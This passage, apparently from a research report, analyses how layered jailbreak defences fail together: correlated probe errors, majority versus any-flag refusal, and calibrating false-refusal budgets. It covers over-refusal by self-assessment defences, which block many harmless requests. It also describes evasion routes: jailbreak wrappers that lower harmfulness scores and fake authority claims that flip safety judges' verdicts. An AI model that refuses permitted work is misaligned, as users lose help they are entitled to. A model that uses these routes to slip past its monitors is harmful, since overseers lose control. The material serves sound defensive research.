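2. Run every probe on every request in a fresh context, so that no probe's answer can influence another's.
3. Count how often each pattern of flags occurs, keeping attacks and harmless requests apart.
4. Count the attacks that every probe missed, and compute phi for each pair of probes within each class.

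The table gives invented results for three questions put to one model. Question A asks whether the request is harmful, B asks what the user is trying to achieve and whether that is harmful, and C asks whether a strict reviewer would block the request.

| Questions that flagged | 400 attacks | 1,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 270 | 14 |
| A and B only | 20 | 4 |
| A and C only | 16 | 5 |
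| B and C only | 14 | 3 |
| A only | 12 | 17 |
| B only | 10 | 15 |
| C only | 8 | 19 |
| None | 50 | 923 |

The three questions miss 20.5%, 21.5% and 23% of the 400 attacks. If their errors were independent, all three would miss about four of the same attacks. All three miss the same 50, so any-flag refusal lets through 12.5% of attacks. Majority voting lets through 20%, hardly better than the 20.5% for question A alone. A and B both miss 58 attacks, which gives a phi coefficient of 0.61, and the other two pairs have similar values. On harmless requests, phi averages 0.44, and the overlap keeps any-flag's false-refusal rate at 7.7% instead of the 11.3% expected from independent errors.

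Pooling attacks and harmless requests would distort the calculation, because two fairly accurate probes agree about most requests even if their errors are independent within each class. For example, if two such probes each flag 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, their verdicts have a phi of 0.58 in a set with equal numbers of each class.

Wrong labels can create a correlation too. Suppose 2% of the requests labelled as attacks are harmless and every probe rightly passes them. If each probe appears to miss 5% of attacks, the wrong labels produce a phi of about 0.39 between probes that are otherwise independent. The requests that every probe missed are therefore the first to check by hand.

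Fifty joint misses in 400 attacks give a 95% confidence interval of about 9.6% to 16.1% for the joint miss rate, but only if the attacks are independent. If forty of the fifty came from one jailbreak template, they are closer to one observation than to forty. Sorting the joint misses by type of jailbreak also helps in fixing them, because a team can often build a specialised probe for a single type.

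Some attacks are harder for any defence, so a high phi between two probes doesn't explain why they fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a phi of 0.62 between the outcomes of two runs of the same attack on an undefended model. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include a guard model, controlling for how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit removed 71% of the association. The cause of the shared failures doesn't change the any-flag miss rate, but it affects whether replacing one of the probes would help.

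### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarises the correlations among *k* judges with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean phi)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error record has variance *v*, the average of *k* independent records has variance *v*/*k*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*k* − 1) × mean phi. The effective number of votes is the number of independent records whose average would have the same variance.

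With a mean phi of 0.61, the three questions in the invented example are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.61) = 1.35 independent votes. Adding more questions with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.61, or about 1.6.

Since the formula describes an average, it is a reasonable guide to how much a vote or a mean score gains from extra judges. Any-flag refusal depends instead on the chance that all the judges miss an attack, which the formula predicts poorly. In the earlier blind-spot example, the three probes have 1.7 effective votes, but any-flag refusal could miss anywhere from 0.5% to 10.3% of attacks with the same pairwise correlations. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which tests whether rule-based checks and language-model judges fail independently, also distinguishes Kish's number from the quantity it measures.

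The error can be enormous when misses are rare. Nine probes that each miss 2% of attacks, with a phi of 0.1 for every pair, have five effective votes. Five independent probes with the same miss rate would all miss about three attacks in a billion, but the nine correlated probes could all miss 0.24%, or about one in 420. A team that reports an effective number of votes should therefore also report how many attacks every probe missed.

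### Different models, similar mistakes

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

The models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mean correlation (phi) between two models' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges that kept the same individual error patterns but erred independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than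 one would be expected if their errors were independent. With 2.18 independent votes, about 86 would be expected, so Kish's number overestimates unanimous errors here.

Ambiguous pairs can't be the main explanation for the models' shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On more ambiguous pairs, the models may have shared a defensible reading that most annotators rejected.

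More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy and also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. Across four data sets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one data set but did worse than a plain vote on another.

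Better aggregation could still improve results. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that judges are conditionally independent, and these judges plainly weren't. Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results on toxic comments by modelling the dependence.

The figure of 2.18 shouldn't be applied to jailbreak probes, because Kohli's task had three possible answers and high error rates, and its sentences weren't written to fool a model. The method still applies, and the results are also a reason not to choose probes by brand. The two most correlated models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a phi of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard pairs.

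Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on a much larger scale. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Replacing two weak guards with two stronger ones may therefore reduce each guard's misses while making the remaining misses overlap more.

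Their measure is uninformative for yes-or-no probes. Two probes that both miss an attack have necessarily given the same wrong answer, so the measure would always be 100%. A defender needs to know how often both probes are wrong.

Some evidence on this comes from refusals. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 prompts, and all seven did so for 18. The four Qwen and Llama models each responded harmfully to between 1.5% and 3.1% of prompts, so if their failures were independent, even those four would hardly ever have all failed on the same prompt. Another 43 prompts got harmful responses from all three Gemma models but from none of the others. On those prompts, any Qwen or Llama model would have worked as a backup to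 a Gemma model, but another Gemma model would not.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, compared mixed safety panels with a panel built from one model. Five models responded to 5,000 prompts, and the three small judges on each panel voted on whether each response was harmful. The mixed panels were all 20 possible trios from a pool of six models. The one-model panel was three copies of Llama-3.1-8B with the same prompt. A much larger model supplied the reference labels. The table gives the median over the mixed trios.

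| Model that wrote the responses | Mixed panels: harmful caught, false flags | Three copies of Llama: harmful caught, false flags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6%, 3.5% | 49.6%, 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4%, 4.7% | 51.4%, 6.4% |
| Microsoft's phi-4 | 21.6%, 2.9% | 30.6%, 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5%, 10.8% | 37.9%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2%, 12.9% | 36.6%, 4.8% |

The paper presents the GLM rows as evidence that diversity reduces shared false alarms. But in every row, the panel that raised fewer false flags also caught fewer harmful responses, so it could just have been less strict. The mixed panels also contained judges that were better or worse than Llama. Isolating the effect of mixing would require matching the panels' false-flag rates and their members' accuracy.

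### Asking the same question again

The copies of Llama in that experiment received identical prompts, so their votes differed only because of random sampling. As with Watts and Sokol's repeated checks, repetition averages out this variation but does not remove systematic error.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide data in *SafeLawBench* that separate the two. They asked 20 models 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety and collected five answers to each question. The last column below shows how often all five would be wrong if every question were equally hard and the answers were independent.

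| Model | Average error rate | Wrong all five times | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.1% | 18.3% | 0.03% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 12.4% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 15.0% | 0.6% |

Claude and GPT-4o had nearly the same average error rate, but Claude's errors were almost all systematic, so asking again after a wrong answer almost never helped. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong far more often, yet it answered more questions correctly at least once in five tries than Claude did. Some of this must be lucky guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice, and a defence that acted on any of five guesses would also act on many wrong ones.

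Majority voting over repeated answers raised average accuracy for 18 of the 20 models. The gain was largest for Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied the most, and tiny for Claude. Vicuna-13B, which was right only about 30% of the time, lost 0.6 points.

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers from two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Agreement among samples didn't reliably indicate correctness either. On the group of questions where Llama's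 samples agreed most, its majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

This is Condorcet's theorem applied to one question at a time. Suppose a self-assessment flags a particular jailbreak on 30% of attempts. A majority vote over nine attempts would flag it only 10% of the time, while any-flag refusal would flag it 96% of the time. But any-flag refusal over nine attempts would also refuse a harmless request 61% of the time if a single attempt flags that request 10% of the time.

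Repeated questions are even less useful if they share one line of reasoning. A designer might save money by having a model analyse a request once and then asking it several questions about the analysis. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) studied this arrangement on mathematics problems, stopping a model partway through its reasoning and asking for its current answer in two different wordings. Early in the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, though neither was noticeably more accurate overall. Three consecutive readings of the same reasoning often agreed on an answer that the model later corrected. Agreement in that setting mostly reflects the shared reasoning, so each probe needs a fresh context.

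### One message that every judge reads

Even in fresh contexts, a model's self-assessments all read the same request. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, measured what happens when every judge reads the same misleading text. Six open models labelled items from six safety data sets as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message from six simulated peers. The peers all gave the wrong label in one condition and abstained in the control.

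| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average model | Majority of six |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After the peers abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After the peers gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

The misleading message made the panel worse than its average member. Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict most judges give, and the message led most of them to the wrong verdict on every harmless item. Hu and Qu also calculated the panel's error rate assuming the models erred independently at their new, higher rates, and this too gave 100%. The panel failed because the message raised all the models' error rates at once. A test without such a message would have missed the problem, however carefully it measured phi.

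A jailbreak prompt can be the same kind of common cause. Every probe that reads the request reads the attacker's text, so a disguise that makes one self-assessment less likely to flag the request may do the same to the others. The attacker can also revise the text until it works, whereas Hu and Qu used fixed messages.

The analogy has a weak point, because a jailbreak pushes verdicts towards "safe" and the models rarely followed their peers in that direction. They adopted the peers' label only 16.8% of the time when it was "safe", compared with 75.3% when it was "unsafe". Voting held up well against the push towards "safe", as the wrong-label message raised the average model's miss rate on harmful items from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the majority vote's only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

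A different message, in which a supposed senior authority called a harmful item safe, was more effective. It made Qwen2.5-7B reverse 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B reverse 75.8%. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-32B each reversed about a third, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B reversed none. An any-flag rule over all six models would still have worked because these two kept their verdicts, though OLMo's result tells us little, since it tended to call everything unsafe when asked a second time. If the rule had used three self-assessments by Qwen2.5-7B instead, all three would probably have reversed.

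Changing what each probe reads can weaken the common cause of their failures. For example, a probe that reads only the drafted response does not see the attacker's claim of authority unless the response repeats it.

### Self-predictions and internal scores

Another possible self-assessment is to ask the model whether it would refuse the request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models this question and then gave them the same requests in a fresh context. The test used 300 requests, from plainly safe to plainly harmful, along with paraphrases of each.

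Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. For requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to 75–79% for the two Claude models and 56–69% for the other two. Stated confidence didn't reliably identify the mistakes, as 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest confidence rating.

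A model that predicted its own refusals perfectly would flag exactly the requests it was going to refuse anyway. Under an any-flag rule, those flags would add nothing to a defence that already relies on the model's refusals. The prediction helps only when the model predicts that it will refuse a harmful request and then complies. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied in 60 of about 900 trials, and made the opposite error in only three. Its errors were most common on requests that Gondil had classed as likely harmful, so some of the extra flags would have been useful.

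These were ordinary requests, and a model's judgment may differ from its behaviour much more under a jailbreak. The models Ding and colleagues tested often recognised a jailbreak as harmful but still handled it unsafely. This suggests that a probe is better used to ask whether a request is harmful than whether the model would refuse it.

Scores computed from a model's internals can have the same redundancy. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a score on Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then checked whether it caught successful jailbreaks. They wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak text, and 27 produced harmful output. The AUROC for success was 0.22, so a randomly chosen successful attack had a 22% chance of scoring as more harmful than a randomly chosen failed one, compared with 50% for random guessing.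 The wrappers that worked on the model also tended to make the request score as less harmful.

With the threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would otherwise have succeeded. If the model's refusal and the filter are treated as two probes, the refusal missed 27% of attacks, the filter missed 65%, and both missed 23%, so their misses were modestly correlated (phi of about 0.26). If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 17.6%, and the filter would have stopped about 9 of the 27 attacks instead of 4. The correlation therefore removed more than half of the filter's expected benefit.

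The model's internals did contain the missing information. When Luo and colleagues trained a readout of the same features to predict which attacks had succeeded, its AUROC was 0.93 on wrapped harmful prompts. It fell to 0.88 on a type of wrapper left out of training and 0.73 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. A team building an activation probe as a backup should therefore train and test it on attacks that get past the model, though the probe's advantage will probably shrink as attacks change.

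### Several wordings, one model

None of these experiments measures how often several differently worded safety questions, put to one model, all miss the same jailbreak, which is the quantity that matters most for a panel of self-assessments. Searches of arXiv found no study that reports it. Kohli reworded the prompt, with almost no effect on the effective number of votes, but each time gave all nine models the same wording. This shows that the models remain correlated with one another under a new prompt, but it doesn't estimate the correlation between two prompts on one model.

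The closest estimate of that correlation comes from online shopping. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, each with three substantially different prompts, on checking product details, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The mean correlation between errors was 0.53 for two prompts on the same model and 0.34 for two different models. By Kish's formula, three prompts on one model are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and one prompt on each of three models to about 1.8. Majority voting was correct 89.9% of the time with three prompts on one model and 91.8% with three models. All 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

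These correlations may be too low. Scarinci and colleagues accepted most labels without human review when the panel's majority agreed with the label assigned during data generation, so an error shared by the majority and the generator counted as correct.

If the same correlations held for jailbreaks, adding a second prompt would still help. Two probes that each miss 20% of attacks would both miss 12.5% of attacks with a phi of 0.53 and 9.4% with a phi of 0.34, compared with 4% if they were independent. But there is no strong reason to expect the correlations to transfer, because product listings, unlike jailbreaks, aren't designed to get past the check.

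How often a judge gives the same answer under different prompts doesn't show how often its errors are shared across those prompts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used one Llama-3.1-8B judge with three prompt variants to classify how models had behaved in about 2.5 million outputs. All three variants gave the same label to 75.1% of outputs, and their average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.747. Without correct labels, these figures could come from three accurate judges or from three that make the same mistakes. For example, in a yes-or-no task with equal classes, two judges that are each right 93% of the time and err independently would have a kappa of about 0.74.

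The wording of a question does affect verdicts beyond random sampling. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that, on every task, they agreed with themselves less often when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning than when the identical prompt was repeated. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a safety policy changed different models' verdicts on mostly different items. For any two models, fewer than a fifth of the items that changed for either one changed for both. This is mildly encouraging for panels of different models, but a changed verdict can be either a correction or a new mistake.

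Some results from earlier defences do count joint misses by a single model, though they compare a judgment about a request with the model's own refusal to answer it:

| Model and attack | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in SelfDefend, PAIR | 10% | 3.6% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 in SelfDefend, requests in Bengali | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM | 20.8% | 15.8% | 0.21 |

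Phi ranges from near zero to 0.43 across just three cases, two of which involve the same model and the same pair of checks. A single correlation measured on a mixed set of attacks would therefore be a poor predictor of how a panel handles a new attack.

A small experiment could measure the missing correlation between a model's self-assessment errors. A team could run three wordings of the self-assessment question twice each on the same labelled attacks, then compute phi between the errors from repeats of one wording and between those from different wordings. Phi between repeats shows how much of the error is systematic for a fixed question. If phi between wordings is nearly as high, rewording the question adds little beyond what repeating it would.

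## Setting thresholds and checking the false-refusal rate

An operator who wants the whole system to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests can divide the 1% among the probes and tune each one alone, or run all the probes together on harmless requests and tune the combined rule. Dividing the 1% requires no knowledge of how the probes' false flags overlap, but it can leave part of the 1% unused.

### Dividing the budget

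For any-flag refusal, the method has two steps:

1. Give each probe a share of the budget, so that the shares add up to 1%.
2. Set each probe's threshold so that it flags its share of harmless requests.

The system can't then exceed 1%, because its false-refusal rate is never higher than the sum of the probes' false-flag rates.

For the three Gaussian probes in the earlier examples, an equal split of a 1% false-refusal budget allows each probe 0.333%, which puts every threshold at 2.71. If the scores are independent, the system refuses 0.997% of harmless requests, which is almost the whole budget. It refuses 0.74% if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, and only 0.333% if all three probes always flag the same harmless requests.

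The shares don't have to be equal. If a yes-or-no probe has no adjustable threshold and flags 0.6% of harmless requests, that leaves 0.4% to divide among the other probes. A fixed probe that flags more than 1% can't be part of this any-flag system.

Dividing the false-refusal budget among probes also changes the case for adding one. In an appendix to the PARDEN paper, Zhang and colleagues advise against adding a check on the request to the check on the drafted response for their data, because it would nearly double the false-refusal rate and only 4 of 520 attacks were harmful in the request but not in the response. But this comparison leaves both thresholds unchanged. At PARDEN's false-flag rate of 2.0%, two independent checks would refuse 4.0% of harmless requests, whereas two checks set to 1% each would stay within the original 2%. A fairer comparison would test whether the two stricter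 checks together catch more attacks than one check at 2%.

This method is usually a poor choice for majority voting. With three probes, the system refuses a harmless request only if at least two of them flag it, so each probe's false-flag rate can safely be two thirds of the budget, or 0.667%. But if the probes are independent, the system will then refuse only 0.013% of harmless requests, about one seventy-fifth of what the operator allowed.

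### Calibrating the combined rule

The alternative is to measure the overlap on real requests and set one threshold for the whole system:

1. Collect harmless requests that played no part in building or tuning the probes, and split them into two batches.
2. Run every probe on the first batch. Use the results to standardise later scores, by replacing each with the share of first-batch requests that scored lower on that probe.
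3. Run every probe on the second batch and record the largest standardised score for each request.
4. Choose a threshold that only the permitted number of these largest scores exceed.

Under any-flag refusal, the system then refuses any request whose largest standardised score is above the threshold. For a majority vote among three probes, the designer would use the second-largest score instead, because at least two probes flag a request exactly when that score is above the threshold.

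A simpler way to standardise is to subtract each probe's average score and divide by its standard deviation. That works for scores that follow a bell curve, but a probe that gives a few harmless requests extreme scores could then cause most of the false refusals. Ranks avoid this problem. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) combines several detectors of unusual inputs using conformal p-values, which are rank-based estimates of how often an ordinary input would score at least as high. The drawback of ranks is that a score just above the highest in the first batch gets the same rank as a score far above it.

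In the Gaussian example with correlations of 0.8, calibrating the combined rule lowers each threshold from 2.71 to 2.61 and brings the false-refusal rate up to the full 1% allowed. If attacks raise all three scores by 2 and leave the correlations unchanged, the lower thresholds increase the detection rate from 36% to 40%. With independent scores there would be almost no gain.

Measuring the false-refusal rate directly can matter more for yes-or-no probes. In the earlier invented test of three questions, the probes' false-flag rates added up to 11.7%, but any-flag refusal turned away only 7.7% of harmless requests. A designer who set a limit of 8% and looked only at the sum would reject a panel that meets the limit.

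### Allowing for luck in the sample

Suppose the second batch has 6,000 harmless requests, and 60 of them score above the threshold. The threshold then refuses exactly 1% of the batch. Because the batch is only a sample, a threshold set this way will refuse more than 1% of future harmless requests about half the time.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Their scores were Gaussian with a shift of 2 between the classes, as in the examples here. On each data set, they picked the threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but the true rate was below 5% in only about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

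Their solution is to allow fewer false alarms in the sample. Let α be the budget, *N* the number of harmless requests, and δ the risk of exceeding the budget that the operator will accept. The permitted number of false refusals is the largest *m* for which

Σ C(*N*, *j*) αʲ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *m*

The left side is the chance of seeing *m* or fewer false refusals if the true rate were exactly α. For a 1% budget and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

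| Harmless requests in the sample | False refusals permitted | As a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 6,000 | 47 | 0.78% |
| 20,000 | 176 | 0.88% |

A small sample therefore reduces detection, because the threshold has to be stricter than the budget requires. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the scores or the quality of the probes, provided that the sampled requests are independent and come from the same source as future ones.

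With no false refusals, the formula reduces to (1 − α)ᴺ ≤ δ. If none of *N* harmless requests is refused, the true rate is at most about 3/*N* at 95% confidence. A 5% budget therefore needs at least 59 requests. (Tong and colleagues also give figures for a 10% budget and for 90% confidence, but swap the two numbers. A 10% budget at 95% confidence needs 29 requests, and a 5% budget at 90% confidence needs 45.) In the tests reported by *HE-Guardrail*, the detector JBShield rejected none of 1,000 harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% on such prompts.

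To show that a system meets a false-refusal target of 0.05%, the operator needs 5,990 requests with no false refusals. A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail this test, and one whose true rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of passing. With about 39,000 requests, the operator could allow up to 12 false refusals at the same confidence, and the system with half the target rate would pass about 82% of the time.

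Labels also have to be very accurate at this level. If even one attack is mislabelled as harmless and the system rightly refuses it, the system fails the test with 5,990 requests. There will be few refusals, so a person can check each one.

### Choosing among many settings

The formula covers one choice of threshold on one ranked list of scores. If a team tries many combinations of thresholds and keeps the best, some combinations will look acceptable by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once:

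1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, assume that its false-refusal rate is above the budget, and compute a p-value from the calibration data, which is small if they contradict that assumption.
3. Certify the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Deploy any certified setting.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified settings meet the budget. The team can therefore pick the one that catches the most attacks, although its measured detection rate will be slightly too high if the team used the same attacks to pick it.

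The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of settings. Three probes with ten possible thresholds each give 1,000 settings. With 6,000 harmless requests and a 1% limit on the false-refusal rate, each setting can then have at most 31 false refusals, compared with 47 for a single setting fixed in advance.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The team orders the settings in advance, usually from those that flag the least to those that flag the most, so that the settings with the fewest false refusals come first. It then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. For example, it could vary one common threshold instead of three separate ones, which rules out some combinations but makes the test less demanding.

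Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested how often risk budgets hold in practice in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. System One models return a score for a decision instead of writing text. The study compared several of them with other classifiers on six data sets covering content moderation, prompt injection, unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and document search. For the safety tasks, its budget limits the false omission rate, which is the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. It does not limit false refusals.

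The simplest approach in the study treated each score as a true probability and set the threshold equal to the budget. The empirical approach used the best threshold that met the budget on the calibration data, with no margin for chance variation. The table shows how often each approach exceeded the budget on test data. Its first column covers six budgets from 5% to 50%.

| How the threshold was set | Over budget, all budgets | Over budget, 5% budget |
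|---|---|---|
| Equal to the budget | 42.0% | 23 of 34 |
| Empirical | 51.7% | 19 of 23 |
| Learn-then-test | 7.8% | 0 of 10 |

Learn-then-test was much safer, but at the 5% budget it could certify a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and data set. For the other 37, it falls back to blocking every input, or to keeping every document in the search tasks. Messoudi and Mansar accepted a 10% risk of certifying a bad threshold, so a few failures were to be expected. Some of the recorded failures may also be due to noise in the test sets, which had between 250 and 1,050 examples.

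A false-omission budget is hard to apply to a public chatbot because the false omission rate depends on how common attacks are. Between 44% and 67% of the inputs in the four safety data sets were harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that allows every request has a false omission rate of 0.1%, well within a 5% budget.

A third kind of guarantee limits missed attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates a threshold on malicious conversations so that the system stops a chosen share of them before showing the user anything harmful.

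| What the budget limits | Calibration data | Trivial way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless requests refused | Harmless requests | Answer everything |
| Share of attacks missed | Attacks | Refuse everything |
| Harmful share of what the system allows | Both, in realistic proportions | Refuse everything |

The guarantee on missed attacks is the hardest to rely on because it assumes that future attacks will resemble the calibration set, and attackers have an incentive to write ones that don't. Harmless traffic also changes, but not because users are trying to defeat the probes.

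### Yes-or-no self-assessments

A self-assessment that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. A designer who can see the model's logits, the numbers from which it computes the probability of each possible next token, can easily add one. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" and flagged the text when the difference passed a threshold. Varying this threshold gave a full ROC curve for a plain question about harmfulness. For Claude 2.1, they could see only the text of the answer, so the same question gave a single operating point.

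Without access to logits, a designer can ask the model for a rating from 1 to 10, or ask the question several times and count the flags. Both methods give coarse scores. Often the only other option is to reword the question, which can change two different things.

Signal detection theory separates them. Discriminability, written *d*′, measures how well a probe tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Response bias is its general readiness to flag, whatever the request. With detection rate *H* and false-flag rate *F*,

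- *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. A probe with a lower criterion flags more readily. In the Gaussian examples, *d*′ is how much an attack raises a score, and the criterion depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

A probe that catches 80% of attacks and falsely flags 5% of harmless requests has a *d*′ of 2.49 and a criterion of 0.40. If a new wording catches 90% but falsely flags 11.4%, the criterion falls to −0.04 and *d*′ stays at 2.49, so the new wording has only moved the probe along the same ROC curve. If it caught 90% and still falsely flagged 5%, *d*′ would rise to 2.93.

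*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* measured response bias (the criterion) and discriminability (*d*′) in 13 models. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's request. The study tested eight kinds, such as prompts to refuse unsafe requests or to ask about unclear ones, each written at three levels of clarity. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d*′. Clarity explained 19% and 1% respectively, and its effect on *d*′ was not statistically significant.

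Going from the vaguest prompts to the most explicit lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d*′ went from 2.36 to 2.41. With that change, a typical model would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. The choice of model affected *d*′ far more than any change of prompt.

These figures describe whether models refused requests they were asked to answer, so they are only indirect evidence about separate self-assessments. They still give a reason to be suspicious when a reworded probe catches more attacks. In the extreme case, the reworded probe flags everything the original flags and more, so any-flag refusal over both gives the same results as using the reworded probe alone.

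Changing a probe's task can improve discrimination more than changing its wording. With Llama 2 7B, PARDEN raised *d*′ from about 2.0 to 3.3 by asking the model to repeat text instead of asking whether the text was harmful.

### Different kinds of harmless request

Self-assessment can lead a model to refuse many harmless requests, and the rate depends heavily on which requests the test uses. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 defences on six open models. They used two sets of safe prompts, one drawn from ordinary conversations in the Open Assistant data set and the other, XSTest, made up of safe questions that contain alarming words. The table gives the range of outright refusal rates across the six models. Self-Exam asks a model whether its own response is harmful, and a perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

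| Defence | Ordinary prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6–2.8% | 0.4–8.0% |
| Self-Exam | 3.2–5.9% | 4.8–21.6% |
| SelfDefend | 4.4–67.7% | 17.2–80.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 42.9–44.9% | 11.6–20.4% |

SelfDefend's rates are far worse than the loss of under three percentage points measured earlier with GPT-4, so an operator can't assume that a self-assessment will behave the same way on a smaller model. Much of its protection here came from response bias, a greater tendency to refuse safe and unsafe prompts alike. With Qwen2-7B, it cut the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that got through from 15.0% to 0.5%, but refusals of safe ones rose from 8.0% to 52.4%. *d*′, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart, barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.5. With Mistral-7B, it fell from at least 2.3 to about 1.5.

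The self-assessments refused more of the alarming questions, while the perplexity filter refused more of the ordinary conversation, so a test set that looks difficult is not always the cautious choice for calibration.

A service's overall false-refusal rate depends on its mix of harmless requests, even if the rate for each kind stays the same. With Self-Exam, Qwen2-7B refused 3.2% of ordinary prompts and 21.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. If 5% of a service's harmless traffic resembles XSTest, the overall rate is 4.1%. If 30% does, as might happen on a service for nurses or crime writers, the rate is 8.7%.

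In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of written instructions, and then applied them to two sets of real chatbot traffic, ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK, an activation probe that compares a prompt with harmless and harmful examples at each layer, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

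The threshold was too low mainly because the Dolly prompts used for calibration got lower scores than real users' prompts. The small size of the calibration set, 200 prompts, mattered less, since calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false-flag rates. None of the finite-sample guarantees protects against this mismatch, because they all assume that the calibration requests resemble future ones.

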